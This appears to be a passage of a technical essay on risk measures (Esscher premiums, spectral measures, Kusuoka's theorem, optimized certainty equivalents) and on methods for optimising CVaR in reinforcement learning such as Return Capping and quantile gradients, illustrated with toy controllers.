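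The best-known case is the Esscher premium, with w(x) = e^(λx) for some λ > 0. Zehnwirth (1981) says in *The Esscher Premium Principle* that Bühlmann devised and named it in 1980. At λ = 0.05, the premium is 1.5 for A, 60 for B and 5.7 for C. The Kamps premium uses the weight 1 − e^(−x/λ), which rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so all very severe losses have almost the same weight.

For small λ, the Esscher premium is approximately the mean plus λ times the variance. A designer still cannot guarantee a premium near the mean by choosing a small λ because, as Gerber (1981) noted in a reply to Zehnwirth, there is always some risk whose premium is substantially above its mean, however small λ is. At λ = 0.05, the approximation gives 1.45 for A, close to the true 1.55, but 5.95 for B, whose premium is 60. The error for B is large because the variance grows with the square of the largest loss,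 while the weight grows exponentially.

Sendov and colleagues began with an insurer that wants to convert all its premiums into one weighted premium. For a given loss, the insurer must find the λ at which the weighted premium equals the original, which is easier if the weighted premium rises with λ. They prove that it never falls if, for any θ < λ, the ratio of the weight at λ to the weight at θ does not fall as the loss x rises. This is because moving from θ to λ reweights an already reweighted distribution by this ratio, which by Chebyshev's inequality cannot lower the mean. For the Esscher premium, the ratio is e^((λ−θ)x), which rises with x.

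A designer could try the same conversion for CVaR. B's Esscher premium equals its CVaR of 20 when λ ≈ 0.032. At that λ, the premiums for A and C are 1.3 and 3.6, but their CVaRs are 10 and 30. No finite λ gives A or C its CVaR, because CVaR puts all the weight on their failures, while exponential weighting always leaves some on harmless runs.

The Esscher premium is translation invariant, since adding c to every loss multiplies all weights by e^(λc), and this factor cancels. It is not positively homogeneous, because doubling the losses has the same effect on the weights as doubling λ. The premium with w(x) = x is positively homogeneous but not translation invariant. Wang (1996) reports Reich's result that several premiums from utility theory, including the Esscher premium, each lack one of the two properties.

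No weighted premium with a rising weight is both positively homogeneous and translation invariant. Consider a loss of L with probability p and 0 otherwise. The reweighted probability of L depends only on p and the ratio w(L)/w(0), so positive homogeneity requires this ratio to be the same for every L > 0. All positive losses then have the same weight. Translation invariance requires w(L)/w(0) to equal w(L + c)/w(c) for every c > 0. The second ratio is 1 because L + c and c are both positive, so a loss of 0 also has this weight. (If w(0) were 0, translation invariance would force w(c) to be 0 for every c.) A constant weight gives the mean, so the mean is the only coherent weighted premium.

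### When more harm lowers the score

A weighted premium can fail a more basic requirement than these two. Under w(x) = x, B has a score of 100. Suppose that an engineer changes B so that every run that used to be harmless now loses 50, and the failures stay as they were. The new score is

(0.01 × 100² + 0.99 × 50²) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 50) = 2,575 / 50.5 ≈ 51.

The controller now causes harm in every run, and its score has fallen by almost half. Harmless runs had zero weight, but the runs that lose 50 have positive weight, so failures no longer receive all the probability under Q. CVaR at 5% rises from 20 to 60.

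A learning algorithm that minimised this score could exploit the flaw. If it could choose the loss in B's harmless runs, it would set that loss to about 9.1, which would lower the score to 18.2 but raise the mean loss from 1 to 10.

The Esscher premium has the same flaw. At λ = 0.05, the engineer's change lowers B's premium from 60 to about 55.5. To find the cause in general, let h be the score and let the loss xᵢ in outcome i increase slightly. For a smooth weight, the score changes in proportion to

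w(xᵢ) − (h − xᵢ)·w′(xᵢ),

where w′ is the slope of w. The first term is the direct effect of the larger loss. The second term arises because outcome i gains weight, which pulls the average down towards xᵢ if xᵢ is below h. Under w(x) = x, the pull is stronger whenever xᵢ is less than half of the score. For the Esscher premium, it is stronger whenever xᵢ is below h − 1/λ, which at λ = 0.05 means any loss more than 20 below the score.

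Some weights that rise slowly avoid the problem if no run can lose more than a known maximum M. The score never exceeds M but can come arbitrarily close to it, so the weighted premium is monotone exactly when (M − x)·w′(x) never exceeds w(x), or equivalently when (M − x)·w(x) never rises with x. This limits the weight of a loss x to M/(M − x) times the weight of a harmless run, so a loss of half the maximum can have at most twice that weight. With M = 200 and the steepest permitted weight, the scores are 1.05 for A, 1.98 for B and 1.75 for C, all close to the means.

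The expected penalty itself does not fall when losses increase, because φ is increasing. The engineer's change raises B's expected squared loss from 100 to 2,575 because the average weight rises from 1 to 50.5, which more than offsets the fall in the reweighted mean. The average weight complicates a comparison with CVaR because it differs between policies, but without it the measure is no longer monotone.

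Coherent measures don't need such a factor, because they take the maximum expected loss over a set of densities that doesn't depend on the loss. In a weighted premium, each loss determines its own density, so the old density can no longer be used once the loss changes.

A related maximum does produce the Esscher density. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, use an identity that for losses reads

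(1/λ)·log E[e^(λX)] = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − D(Q, P)/λ },

where D(Q, P) is the relative entropy, the average under Q of the logarithm of the density. It is zero when Q = P and grows as the two move apart. The maximum occurs at the Esscher density, but the value on the left is the Esscher premium minus a charge for departing from P. For B at λ = 0.05, the premium is 60, the charge is about 42 and the value is about 18. After the engineer's change the value rises to about 52. The premium falls only because it leaves out the charge, which is much smaller after the change.

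### Weights that depend on rank

A weight can depend on how bad an outcome is compared with the policy's other outcomes. An outcome's rank is the share of outcomes that are less bad, from 0 for the mildest to 1 for the worst. *Loading Monotonicity of Weighted Premiums, and Total Positivity Properties of Weight Functions* (2018) describes a variant of the Esscher weight, e^(λF(x)) for an increasing function F, which gives the Aumann–Shapley premium. If F(x) is the policy's own probability of a loss of at most x, the weight is exponential in the outcome's rank.

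*Quantifying non-monotonicity of functions and the lack of positivity in signed measures* (2017) gives a "dual" weighted premium, which applies the same families of weight functions to rank instead of severity. For example, the threshold weight is 1 above some level and 0 below it. Applied to severity, it gives E[X | X > t], the average of all losses above a fixed amount t. With t = 20, this is 100 for B and 30 for C, however often they fail, and it has no value for A, which never loses more than 20. Applied to rank, with the threshold at 0.95, it gives CVaR at 5%. The share of outcomes is then fixed, and the amount at which the tail begins varies from policy to policy. The actuarial literature uses the name "conditional tail expectation" for both measures. Sendov and colleagues use it for the version with a fixed amount, and Pichler uses it for CVaR.

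In general, let σ be a function of rank that is never negative, never falls as the rank rises, and averages 1 over all ranks. The spectral risk measure with spectrum σ is

ρ_σ(X) = E[σ(F(X))·X],

or equivalently the average of σ(u) times the loss at rank u. Pichler traces these measures to work by Acerbi in 2002. Since σ averages 1 for every policy, there is no average weight to divide by.

The formula needs an adjustment when many outcomes have the same loss. B's harmless runs occupy all ranks from 0 to 0.99, but F(0) = 0.99, so the formula would give every one of them the weight for rank 0.99. For CVaR at 5% that weight is 20, and the "density" would be 20 everywhere. Averaging σ over all the ranks that a group of equal losses occupies fixes this. For B's harmless runs the average is 20 × 0.04/0.99 ≈ 0.81, the value found earlier.

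Spectral measures satisfy all four axioms. Raising the loss in some outcomes cannot lower the loss at any rank, so the measure is monotone and the engineer's change cannot improve B's score. Adding a constant to every loss adds it to the loss at every rank, and multiplying every loss by a positive constant multiplies the loss at every rank by the same constant.

With n equally likely outcomes and a list of n weights, the weighted average is highest when larger losses get larger weights, because swapping two weights that are in the wrong order never lowers it. The spectral measure is therefore a maximum over all ways of assigning the weights, and it is subadditive for the same reason as any worst-case expectation. Pichler proves the corresponding result for general distributions. The argument requires that σ never decreases. VaR is not subadditive because it puts all its weight on a single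 rank and none on the worse ones.

Escobar and Pflug (2018) describe two spectra that are easy to apply to the three controllers. The power spectrum σ(u) = s·u^(s−1), where s is a whole number, gives the expected worst loss in s independent runs. This suits a designer who will deploy s copies of a controller and cares about the one that does the most harm. A large reinsurer uses the other spectrum, a step function whose weight is about 0.84 on the mildest 85% of outcomes and rises in steps to about 15 on the worst 0.4%.

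| Rank weight | Largest weight | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst of 2 runs | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Worst of 20 runs | 20 | 8.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Reinsurer's steps | 15 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| CVaR at 5% | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The worst of 20 runs has the same largest weight as CVaR at 5%, so its density is in CVaR's envelope and it never exceeds CVaR. With 24 or more runs, B becomes worse than C. B is also the worst controller under the reinsurer's steps, because the highest weights apply to the worst 0.4% of outcomes and B loses 100 in all of them. Weighting by rank can therefore penalize rare catastrophes as severely as the squared penalty does, if the spectrum rises steeply enough near the top.

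If B's failures were losses of a million instead of 100, their rank would be the same, so a spectral measure would give them the same weight and the measure's value would grow in proportion to the loss. Under w(x) = x, the weight would grow with the loss, so the expected penalty would grow with the square of the loss. A loss of 30 has the same severity weight in every policy, but its rank weight depends on the policy's other losses. Under CVaR at 5%, it has a weight of 20 in C, but it would have a weight of 0 if C also lost 100 in another 5% of its runs. Decision theorists disagree about whether the importance of a harm should depend on what else might have happened.

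### Kusuoka's theorem

A risk measure is law-invariant if it gives the same number to any two losses with the same probability distribution. Expected penalties, VaR and all spectral measures are law-invariant. The larger of the average losses under a wet-day scenario and a dry-day scenario is coherent but not law-invariant, because two faults with the same overall distribution of losses can occur in different weather.

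By Kusuoka's theorem, which Pichler states for bounded losses, every risk measure that is both coherent and law-invariant is the supremum over a set of mixtures of CVaRs at different tail fractions.

The proof is short when there are n equally likely outcomes. Permuting the losses among the outcomes does not change their distribution, so it does not change the risk. The risk envelope must then contain every permutation of each of its densities. For each density, the permutation that gives the highest average loss assigns larger factors to larger losses, and the result is a spectral measure. The maximum over the envelope is therefore a maximum over spectral measures.

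A spectral measure can be written as a mixture of CVaRs. The spectrum of CVaR at tail fraction α is 0 up to rank 1 − α and then jumps to 1/α. If a step spectrum jumps by d at that rank, CVaR at α therefore makes up a proportion d·α of the mixture. The spectrum's starting height is the proportion of the plain mean. For the reinsurer, the mean makes up about 84% of the mixture, and CVaR over the worst 0.4% of outcomes makes up about 3%. A smooth spectrum is a mixture of infinitely many CVaRs.

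For general distributions, the theorem assumes that the probability space is atomless, meaning that any event can be split into less probable ones. Without some such condition, the theorem can fail. For example, suppose there are only two outcomes, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a rule measures risk as the average loss with these probabilities exchanged. This rule is coherent, and it is law-invariant only because no two different losses on this space have the same distribution. A loss of 1 in the more likely outcome and 0 in the other has a risk of 0.4 under the rule but a mean of 0.6. No mixture of CVaRs can be below the mean, so the rule cannot be a supremum of such mixtures. The restriction matters little in practice because, as Pichler notes, one can always extend a probability space by adding a uniform random number.

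Kusuoka's theorem explains why severity weights and coherent measures are hard to reconcile. Any coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses weights them by rank, possibly using the highest value from several spectra. For example, if two teams with different spectra adopt the higher of their numbers, the spectrum that applies can differ from one policy to another.

### Moving risk attitude into losses or into probabilities

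Rosas and colleagues describe a decision problem by three components: the probabilities of the courses of events, the value of each course, and the rule that combines values and probabilities into one number. A planner can make the combining rule risk-averse, or can keep the ordinary mean and change one of the other two components. Rosas and colleagues distinguish these two approaches, and this distinction matches the one between weighting by rank and weighting by severity.

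The change to values, which they call assessment duality, corresponds to applying a penalty function φ. Ranking policies by their expected penalty, E[φ(X)], gives the same order as ranking them by their certainty equivalent, φ⁻¹(E[φ(X)]), which is the sure loss whose penalty equals the expected penalty. For the squared penalty, the certainty equivalents of A, B and C are about 3.2, 10 and 6.7. The designer can choose φ before knowing anything about the policies, then take an ordinary mean of the penalties.

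The change to probabilities, or representation duality, applies to rules that distort the probability of exceeding each level. For losses that are never negative, such a rule has the form

∫ g(P(X > x)) dx, taken over all x ≥ 0,

where g is increasing, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. For CVaR, g(s) is the smaller of s/α and 1. Rosas and colleagues show that the value of the rule is an ordinary mean under a new distribution, whose density at each outcome is the slope of g at the probability of a worse outcome. If g is concave, this density rises with rank, and the rule is a spectral measure. They add that the density depends on how the policy's outcomes rank in value, so that one cannot apply the change without knowing those values.

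Rosas and colleagues also consider exchanges between probabilities and values under an ordinary mean. One exchange multiplies each probability by a factor g, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and divides each value by the same factor. If the values are penalties φ(x) and the factor is the weight w(x), the new values are the plain losses and the new mean is the weighted premium. They show that the ranking of policies stays the same if the factor is a positive constant plus a multiple of the value. For penalties on losses below M, the weight M/(M − x) meets this condition because it equals 1 + φ(x)/M. This is the steepest weight for which the weighted premium is monotone, and the premium then equals the certainty equivalent under φ. The weight w(x) = x does not meet the condition, which is why the squared penalty and its reweighted mean ranked C and the controller that loses 20 differently.

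Pichler shows that rank weighting can also be expressed as a penalty on losses. For any policy and any spectrum σ, he constructs an increasing convex penalty whose ordinary expected value equals the spectral measure. The penalty's slope at a loss x is σ(F(x)), the rank weight of that loss. For CVaR, the penalty is the constant t plus the hinge penalty from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, where t is the policy's VaR. At a tail fraction of 5%, A's penalty is 10 in every run, including the harmless ones, while B's is 0 in harmless runs and 2,000 in failures.

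The two forms give the same total, but Pichler finds that they differ in practice once some of the uncertainty has resolved. He considers an annuity for a person aged 50, where a long life is costly, and uses a CVaR that ignores the 10% of people who die earliest. With changed probabilities, life expectancy at 50 rises by about two years. This safety margin disappears by the age of 60, because a person who has reached 60 is not among the 10%, and the changed probabilities for the remaining years match the original ones. With changed outcomes and the original probabilities, the margin persists, and Pichler recommends this form for calculating an insurer's reserves.

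## When a penalty finds the same best policy as CVaR

The hinge penalty that yields a policy's CVaR begins at that policy's VaR, so the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula does not give a designer one penalty for all policies. However, to find the best policy in a single problem, she needs only one hinge penalty, beginning at the best policy's VaR.

### The right threshold

Let the score of policy π at threshold t be

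S(π, t) = t + E_π[(X − t)₊]/α,

where E_π is the average under that policy's probabilities. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the CVaR of π is the lowest value of S(π, t) over all t. At a fixed t, the score is an expected hinge penalty plus a constant that is the same for every policy, so the score and the hinge penalty rank policies in the same order.

Suppose that π* has the lowest CVaR of all available policies, and that S(π*, t) reaches its minimum at t = t*, which can be the VaR of π*. Let π̂ be any policy that minimises the score at t*. Then

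CVaR(π̂) ≤ S(π̂, t*) ≤ S(π*, t*) = CVaR(π*) ≤ CVaR(π̂).

The first step holds because CVaR is the lowest score over all thresholds, and the second because π̂ minimises the score at t*. The equality holds because t* gives π* its lowest score, and the last step because π* minimises CVaR. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Every policy that minimises the hinge penalty at t* therefore minimises CVaR.

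The proof assumes nothing about the set of policies except that one of them has the lowest CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved the result for continuous loss distributions and later extended their formula to general distributions. *A note on conditional value at risk (CVaR)* (Howlett and Piantadosi, 2007) gives a direct proof of the general formula.

The converse does not hold, because a policy can minimise CVaR without minimising the hinge penalty. For example, a controller that loses 50 with probability 0.01 has a CVaR of 10 at α = 5%, the same as A. But at t* = 10 its score is 18, while A's is 10.

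Among policies A, B and C, A is best by CVaR, and t* = 10. The scores at this threshold and at two wrong ones are as follows.

| Controller | CVaR at 5% | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 10 | Score at t = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 28 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

### The cost of a wrong threshold

At t = 0, the hinge penalty is proportional to the loss, so A and B tie because they have the same mean. At t = 50, losses of 10 and 30 carry no penalty, so A ties with C, whose CVaR is three times as high. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 30 makes A the unique best policy, so the designer doesn't need to choose t exactly in this problem.

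In general, let π̂ minimise the score at a wrong threshold t. By the first two steps of the chain, its CVaR is at most S(π*, t), so it exceeds the lowest possible CVaR by at most S(π*, t) − S(π*, t*). As t rises, the score of π* changes at the rate 1 − P(X > t)/α, which is never above 1 or below 1 − 1/α. This gives two bounds on the extra CVaR:

- If t is too high, it is at most t − t*.
- If t is too low, it is at most (1/α − 1)·(t* − t).

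At α = 5%, each unit by which the designer overshoots can worsen CVaR by at most 1 unit, and each unit by which she undershoots can worsen it by at most 19.

Both bounds are exact in some problems. At t = 50, an overshoot of 40, a controller that always loses 50 ties with A, but its CVaR is 40 higher. For an undershoot, suppose the best controller always loses 10. At t = 0, it ties with a controller that loses 200 in 5% of its runs and nothing in the rest, because both have a mean loss of 10. The second controller's CVaR is 200, which is 19 × 10 higher than the first one's. A designer who is unsure of t* and uses a small tail fraction should therefore choose a t that is more likely to be too high than too low.

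### A threshold that depends on the alternatives

Suppose the designer gets a new option, controller D, which loses 9 in every run. Its CVaR is 9, so it replaces A as the best policy by CVaR, although its mean loss is nine times A's. The hinge penalty with a threshold of 10 gives D and A the same score, 10, because neither ever loses more than 10. To make the penalty choose D, the designer has to lower the threshold to 9, where D scores 9 and A scores 11. She has to change the penalty only because D is available, since her tail fraction and the loss distributions of A, B and C are the same as before.

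She can avoid guessing the threshold by minimising the score S over policies and thresholds together. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that a pair (π, t) minimises S if and only if π minimises CVaR and t minimises S for π. When the loss is a convex function of the decision and the set of permitted decisions is convex, as with the proportions of assets in a portfolio, the joint problem is convex too, so every local minimum is a global one. With a finite sample of scenarios, the portfolio problem becomes a linear programme. A learned controller's loss is usually not a convex function of its parameters.

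Minimising a smooth penalty can also give the policy with the lowest CVaR if the possible loss distributions are similar enough. Rockafellar and Uryasev consider portfolios with normally distributed losses that must earn at least a given average return. The CVaR of such a portfolio is its mean loss plus a constant times its standard deviation. If the required return is binding, the best portfolios all have the same mean loss, so minimising CVaR is the same as minimising variance. It is also the same as minimising the expected squared loss, which is the variance plus the square of the mean.

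When losses are not normally distributed, expected squared loss and CVaR can rank policies differently even if the policies have equal means. Consider a controller that loses 20 in 5% of its runs and nothing in the rest, and another that loses 50.5 in 1% of its runs and 0.5 in the rest. Both have a mean loss of 1. The first has the lower expected squared loss, 20 against about 26, but the second has the lower CVaR, 10.5 against 20.

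### Optimized certainty equivalents

The argument for the hinge penalty works for many other penalties. Let ℓ be a convex penalty that never falls, with ℓ(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero. (If ℓ has a kink there, the slope must be at most 1 on the left and at least 1 on the right.) The measure

min over t of { t + E[ℓ(X − t)] }

is the optimized certainty equivalent for losses. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, return to this idea, which they had introduced in 1986, and show that it produces convex risk measures. Hu (2025), in *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management*, explains the original version, for gains, as a choice between present and future consumption. A person takes a sure amount now and values the uncertain remainder with a utility function. For losses, t is the same allowance for harm as in the Rockafellar–Uryasev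 formula, with ℓ in place of the hinge.

The penalty ℓ(z) = (e^(λz) − 1)/λ gives the entropic measure (1/λ)·log E[e^(λX)], which appeared earlier as a maximum over reweighted distributions. A wrong threshold t doesn't affect the ranking of policies under this penalty, because changing t multiplies e^(λ(x−t)) by the same factor for every loss x. Under the hinge penalty, changing t moves the kink, which can change the ranking.

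Hu reports Ben-Tal and Teboulle's result that, apart from the plain mean, these measures are coherent if and only if ℓ consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, with slope γ₁ for negative inputs and γ₂ for positive inputs, where 0 ≤ γ₁ < 1 < γ₂. An ℓ of this form makes the measure positively homogeneous, because multiplying the loss and the threshold by the same positive number multiplies the whole expression by that number. CVaR has γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1/α.

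The other two-slope penalties produce nothing very exotic. For any t,

t + E[ℓ(X − t)] = γ₁·E[X] + (1 − γ₁)·{ t + E[(X − t)₊]/β }, where β = (1 − γ₁)/(γ₂ − γ₁).

Minimising over t turns the expression in braces into CVaR at tail fraction β, so the measure is a mixture of the mean and a single CVaR. The equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 5% has slopes of 0.5 and 10.5, which are also the lowest and highest densities in its risk envelope.

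The proof for the hinge penalty also works for every optimized certainty equivalent if ℓ(x − t*) replaces the hinge. For two-slope penalties, the error bounds become 1 − γ₁ per unit of overshoot and γ₂ − 1 per unit of undershoot, or 0.5 and 9.5 for the equal mixture. Under the equal mixture, D scores 9 and A scores 5.5, so A remains the best policy when D becomes available, and the threshold does not need to change.

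### CVaR limits and loss aversion

Designers often use CVaR as a limit. They look for the policy with the lowest mean loss, or the highest mean return, among those whose CVaR is at most L. Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, show which penalties this practice implies. For losses, they are

x + λ·( t + (x − t)₊/α − L ), with λ ≥ 0.

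The designer in effect chooses a policy and a threshold to minimise the expected penalty, and an imagined opponent then chooses λ to maximise it. If the policy's CVaR exceeds L, the average of the bracket is positive at every threshold, so the opponent can raise the penalty without limit. If the CVaR is at most L, some threshold makes this average zero or negative. At that threshold, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves only the mean loss.

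Each of these penalties has a slope of 1 below the threshold and 1 + λ/α above it. Andrieu and colleagues interpret the slope above the threshold as a factor of loss aversion, the tendency Kahneman and Tversky found in people to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They calculate the factor for an investor who divides her money between a safe asset worth €1,030 and a stock index with a mean value of €1,144 and a standard deviation of €249. The factor is 6.6 at a tail fraction of 5% and 22 at 1%, far above the median of 2.25 in Kahneman and Tversky's data. A stricter or looser limit changes the investor's portfolio and threshold, but not the factor.

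In this example, λ is the average return an investor could gain by relaxing her CVaR limit by one unit. The factor therefore depends on the market as well as on her, so the comparison does not show that she is unusually afraid of losses. If the index's average advantage over the safe asset were half as large, the factor at 5% would be about 3.5.

In the investor's problem, one value of λ gives the right portfolio. With a short list of controllers, there may be no such value. Suppose the limit is 9.5 and the designer can choose A, D or a new controller that loses 9.5 in 60% of its runs. A exceeds the limit. D and the new controller both meet it, and the new controller is the best choice because its mean loss is 5.7, against 9 for D. The mean plus λ times CVaR is 5.7 + 9.5λ for the new controller, 1 + 10λ for A and 9 + 9λ for D. The average for A and D is 5 + 9.5λ, so at least one of them scores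 lower than the new controller for every λ. This problem does not arise in Andrieu and colleagues' version, where the opponent can choose a different λ for each policy.

### Freezing the weights for one small step

A learning algorithm usually adjusts the parameters of one policy in small steps rather than comparing a list of finished policies. It uses the policy gradient to find the direction that lowers the objective fastest at each step. In *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) derive a gradient formula for the whole class of coherent measures, assuming the risk envelope has an explicit and sufficiently smooth description.

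The proof uses the envelope theorem. A small change in a policy directly changes its losses or their probabilities, and it also changes which density is the least favourable. But the old density already maximised the average loss, so this second change has no first-order effect. The algorithm can therefore hold that density fixed while it calculates a step.

In the simplest case, a step changes the sizes of the losses but not their probabilities, and the gradient is the average change in the loss under the frozen weights. If an engineer reduces the severity of B's failures by 1, CVaR falls by 20 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.2. Hu proves the corresponding rule for optimized certainty equivalents with smooth penalties, where the frozen weight of each loss is the slope of the penalty at that loss.

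In reinforcement learning, a policy's parameters usually change the probabilities of different runs. Weights that averaged 1 before the step may not do so afterwards, and the gradient needs a correction. For CVaR, the correction is to subtract the policy's VaR, v, from the loss:

gradient of CVaR = (1/α) · E[ (X − v)₊ · gradient of log P(run) ].

The last factor shows how a change in the parameters affects the probability of the run. Suppose the only parameter is A's failure probability. More failures would not change A's CVaR, because its worst 5% of runs are all failures already. Subtracting v = 10 from the loss gives the correct gradient, 0. Without the subtraction, the gradient would be the worst-case density on A's failures times the loss, 10 × 10 = 100, as if CVaR rose by 1 for each extra percentage point of failures. For B, v is 0 and the gradient is 20 × 100 = 2,000, so reducing the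 failure probability from 1% to 0.9% lowers CVaR from 20 to 18.

Tamar and colleagues state that the formula also holds for discrete losses, but applying it to C needs care. Any v from 0 to 30 is a valid edge of C's tail, and the formula gives 600 at v = 0 and 0 at v = 30. Each value is correct in only one direction. CVaR falls at a rate of 600 if failures become rarer, and stays the same if they become more common.

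For other coherent measures, Tamar and colleagues sample a batch of runs, solve a convex optimisation problem to find the worst-case weights in the batch, and then average with those weights. They look only for a locally optimal policy, because the risk can depend on the parameters in a non-convex way.

Wherever the gradient of CVaR exists, it equals the gradient of an expected hinge penalty whose threshold is fixed at the current policy's VaR. The hinge penalty therefore agrees with CVaR locally, but its threshold must be updated as the policy changes. To find the global optimum with one fixed penalty, the designer needs to know the optimal policy's VaR before finding that policy.

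### Most runs contribute nothing

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, had already proposed a way to estimate the gradient of CVaR from sampled runs. The estimator uses only the worst α share of each batch, so at α = 5% it discards 95 of every 100 runs.

An algorithm that optimizes CVaR may learn nothing from a good action it tries early in training, because the resulting run is not among the worst. *Return Capping*, a 2025 paper on this problem, calls it "blindness to success", a term taken from Greenberg and colleagues. The gradient can also vanish when the worst runs are all equally bad. For example, an algorithm that starts from A does not lower CVaR by reducing the failure probability from 10% to 6%, although it would have to pass through 6% to get below 5%, where CVaR starts to fall.

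One remedy is to sample bad cases more often. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) describes the standard method for learning from data as a form of rejection sampling, which draws examples from the original distribution and throws away those with a loss below the threshold. Its algorithm instead learns to draw examples from the worst-case distribution while it trains the model. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) also learns the sampling distribution together with the decision, and uses the same distribution to smooth the kink in the hinge. Both methods need some control over which cases come up, and a robot in the real world cannot easily get more examples of its rare accidents.

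### Return Capping

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep the ordinary sampling distribution and use every run. Their algorithm maximises returns and counts every return above a cap as equal to the cap. They state in Proposition 4.1 that if the cap is the VaR of a CVaR-optimal policy, any policy with the highest average capped return is CVaR-optimal.

In terms of losses, the method counts every loss below t* as t*. Since max(x, t*) = t* + (x − t*)₊, this is the hinge penalty at the right threshold, up to constants. Mead and colleagues prove the result differently, by splitting a policy's runs into the worst α share and the rest. After the adjustment, the worst share averages at least CVaR(π*), because no policy has a lower CVaR, and the rest average at least t*. The overall average is therefore at least α·CVaR(π*) + (1 − α)·t*. The policy π* reaches this bound, so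 any policy that minimises the average must reach it too. Its CVaR must then equal that of π*. With t* = 10, the averages are 10 for A, 10.9 for B and 11 for C.

A run that avoids serious harm now gets the best possible score, and the algorithm makes the actions in it more likely. Early in training, when most runs are worse than t*, most of them get different scores, so the algorithm can learn from the differences. Mead and colleagues divide the capped return among the steps of a run, which requires keeping track of the total so far.

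Mead and colleagues have to estimate the cap, because the best policy is unknown. After each update, they move the cap a fixed fraction of the way (0.2 to 0.8 in their experiments) towards the VaR of the latest batch. They also set a minimum cap, which for losses is a maximum threshold. Without it, a very bad early policy would push the threshold so high that nearly all runs would receive the same score. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe maximum, because it is at least CVaR(π*), which is at least the VaR of π*. A designer who knew only C could start with a threshold of 30. Mead and colleagues often use a policy that does nothing, and set the minimum cap slightly above its CVaR.

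Proposition 4.1 does not guarantee that this procedure finds the right cap. Suppose the current controller is A and the alternative is a variant of D that loses 9 in 99% of its runs and 11 in the other 1%. The variant has the lower CVaR, 9.4 against 10. But the threshold is A's VaR of 10, where the variant scores 10.2 and A scores 10, so the algorithm keeps A and the threshold stays at 10. If the algorithm had started with the variant, the threshold would have been 9, where the variant scores 9.4 and A scores 11, and the algorithm would have kept the variant.

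Mead and colleagues compare the method with three others. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, maximises the mean return. CVaR-PG is the unmodified estimator that uses only the worst runs, and CVaR-PPO, which they introduce, applies PPO to those runs. They chose tasks in which the policy with the best mean differs clearly from the one with the best CVaR. In the betting game, for instance, a player makes six bets and wins each with probability 0.8. Betting everything every time maximises the mean but loses everything in about 74% of games. In the driving task, a highway has an average cost of 6.4 but sometimes reaches 18, while a lane averages 7.3 and never exceeds 8.

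| Task | Tail fraction | Return Capping | CVaR-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betting game | 20% | Highest CVaR | Lower CVaR |
| Driving | 5% | About equal to CVaR-PPO's successful runs | 2 of 8 training runs never learned to reach the goal |
| Guarded maze, continuous | 5% | 6 of 6 training runs found the best policy | 2 of 6 found it |
| Guarded maze, discrete | 20% | Found the best policy in about half as many steps | Found the best policy |
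| Lunar Lander | 20% | Landed on the safe side without excessive caution | Landed on the safe side but stayed overcautious |

CVaR-PG did much worse. It learned to bet nothing in the betting game, never reached the goal in the continuous maze and found no successful policy in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. These results support the claim that using all the runs helps, but six or eight training runs per method are too few to estimate failure rates precisely.

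The results also depend on the minimum cap. A penalty with exactly the right optimum can still guide an algorithm poorly when the algorithm is far from that optimum. In the betting game, the best cap was the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, the value in Proposition 4.1. The same choice worked worst in both mazes, where the safe route is about twice as long as the route past the guard. With a high cap, the algorithm settled on the short route before discovering the safe one. A lower cap made it indifferent to route length at first, so it explored more. In Lunar Lander, the do-nothing policy did not give a reliable cap. Mead and colleagues had to use the CVaR of a policy trained to maximise the mean, and learning that policy took another 400,000 steps.

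### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, address the same waste of samples without choosing a cap. CVaR is the average of VaR over all tail fractions between 0 and α, so a weighted sum of CVaR and this average has the same value as CVaR whatever the weights. They maximise this sum and benefit from estimating its two parts differently. They estimate the CVaR part from the worst runs, as before, and the VaR part with a recursive equation that relates the quantiles of the return in one state to those in the next, so every step of every run supplies information.

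They tested the method in a maze, a version of Lunar Lander and a pendulum-balancing task, with ten training runs each. Each update used 20 simulated runs. The ordinary CVaR estimator therefore learned from only two runs per update in the maze, where α was 10%, and four in the other tasks, where α was 20%. The new method learned the safe route quickly and reliably in the maze. In Lunar Lander, it achieved the highest CVaR and was the only method that landed on the safe side nearly every time. Return Capping achieved high returns in all three tasks, but it did not consistently find the safe route in the maze or avoid the risky region in the pendulum task.

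The comparison may put Return Capping at a disadvantage. In the maze, Luo and Delage gave it the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, the choice that had worked worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes. They also replaced its PPO updates with a simpler method to compare all the algorithms on the same terms, and they acknowledge that this may make their results differ from the original ones. Luo and Delage's method has no convergence guarantee. The part that learns from quantiles has the right optimum if it is given the quantiles of the best policy, but it is not known whether it reaches that optimum from an arbitrary starting point.

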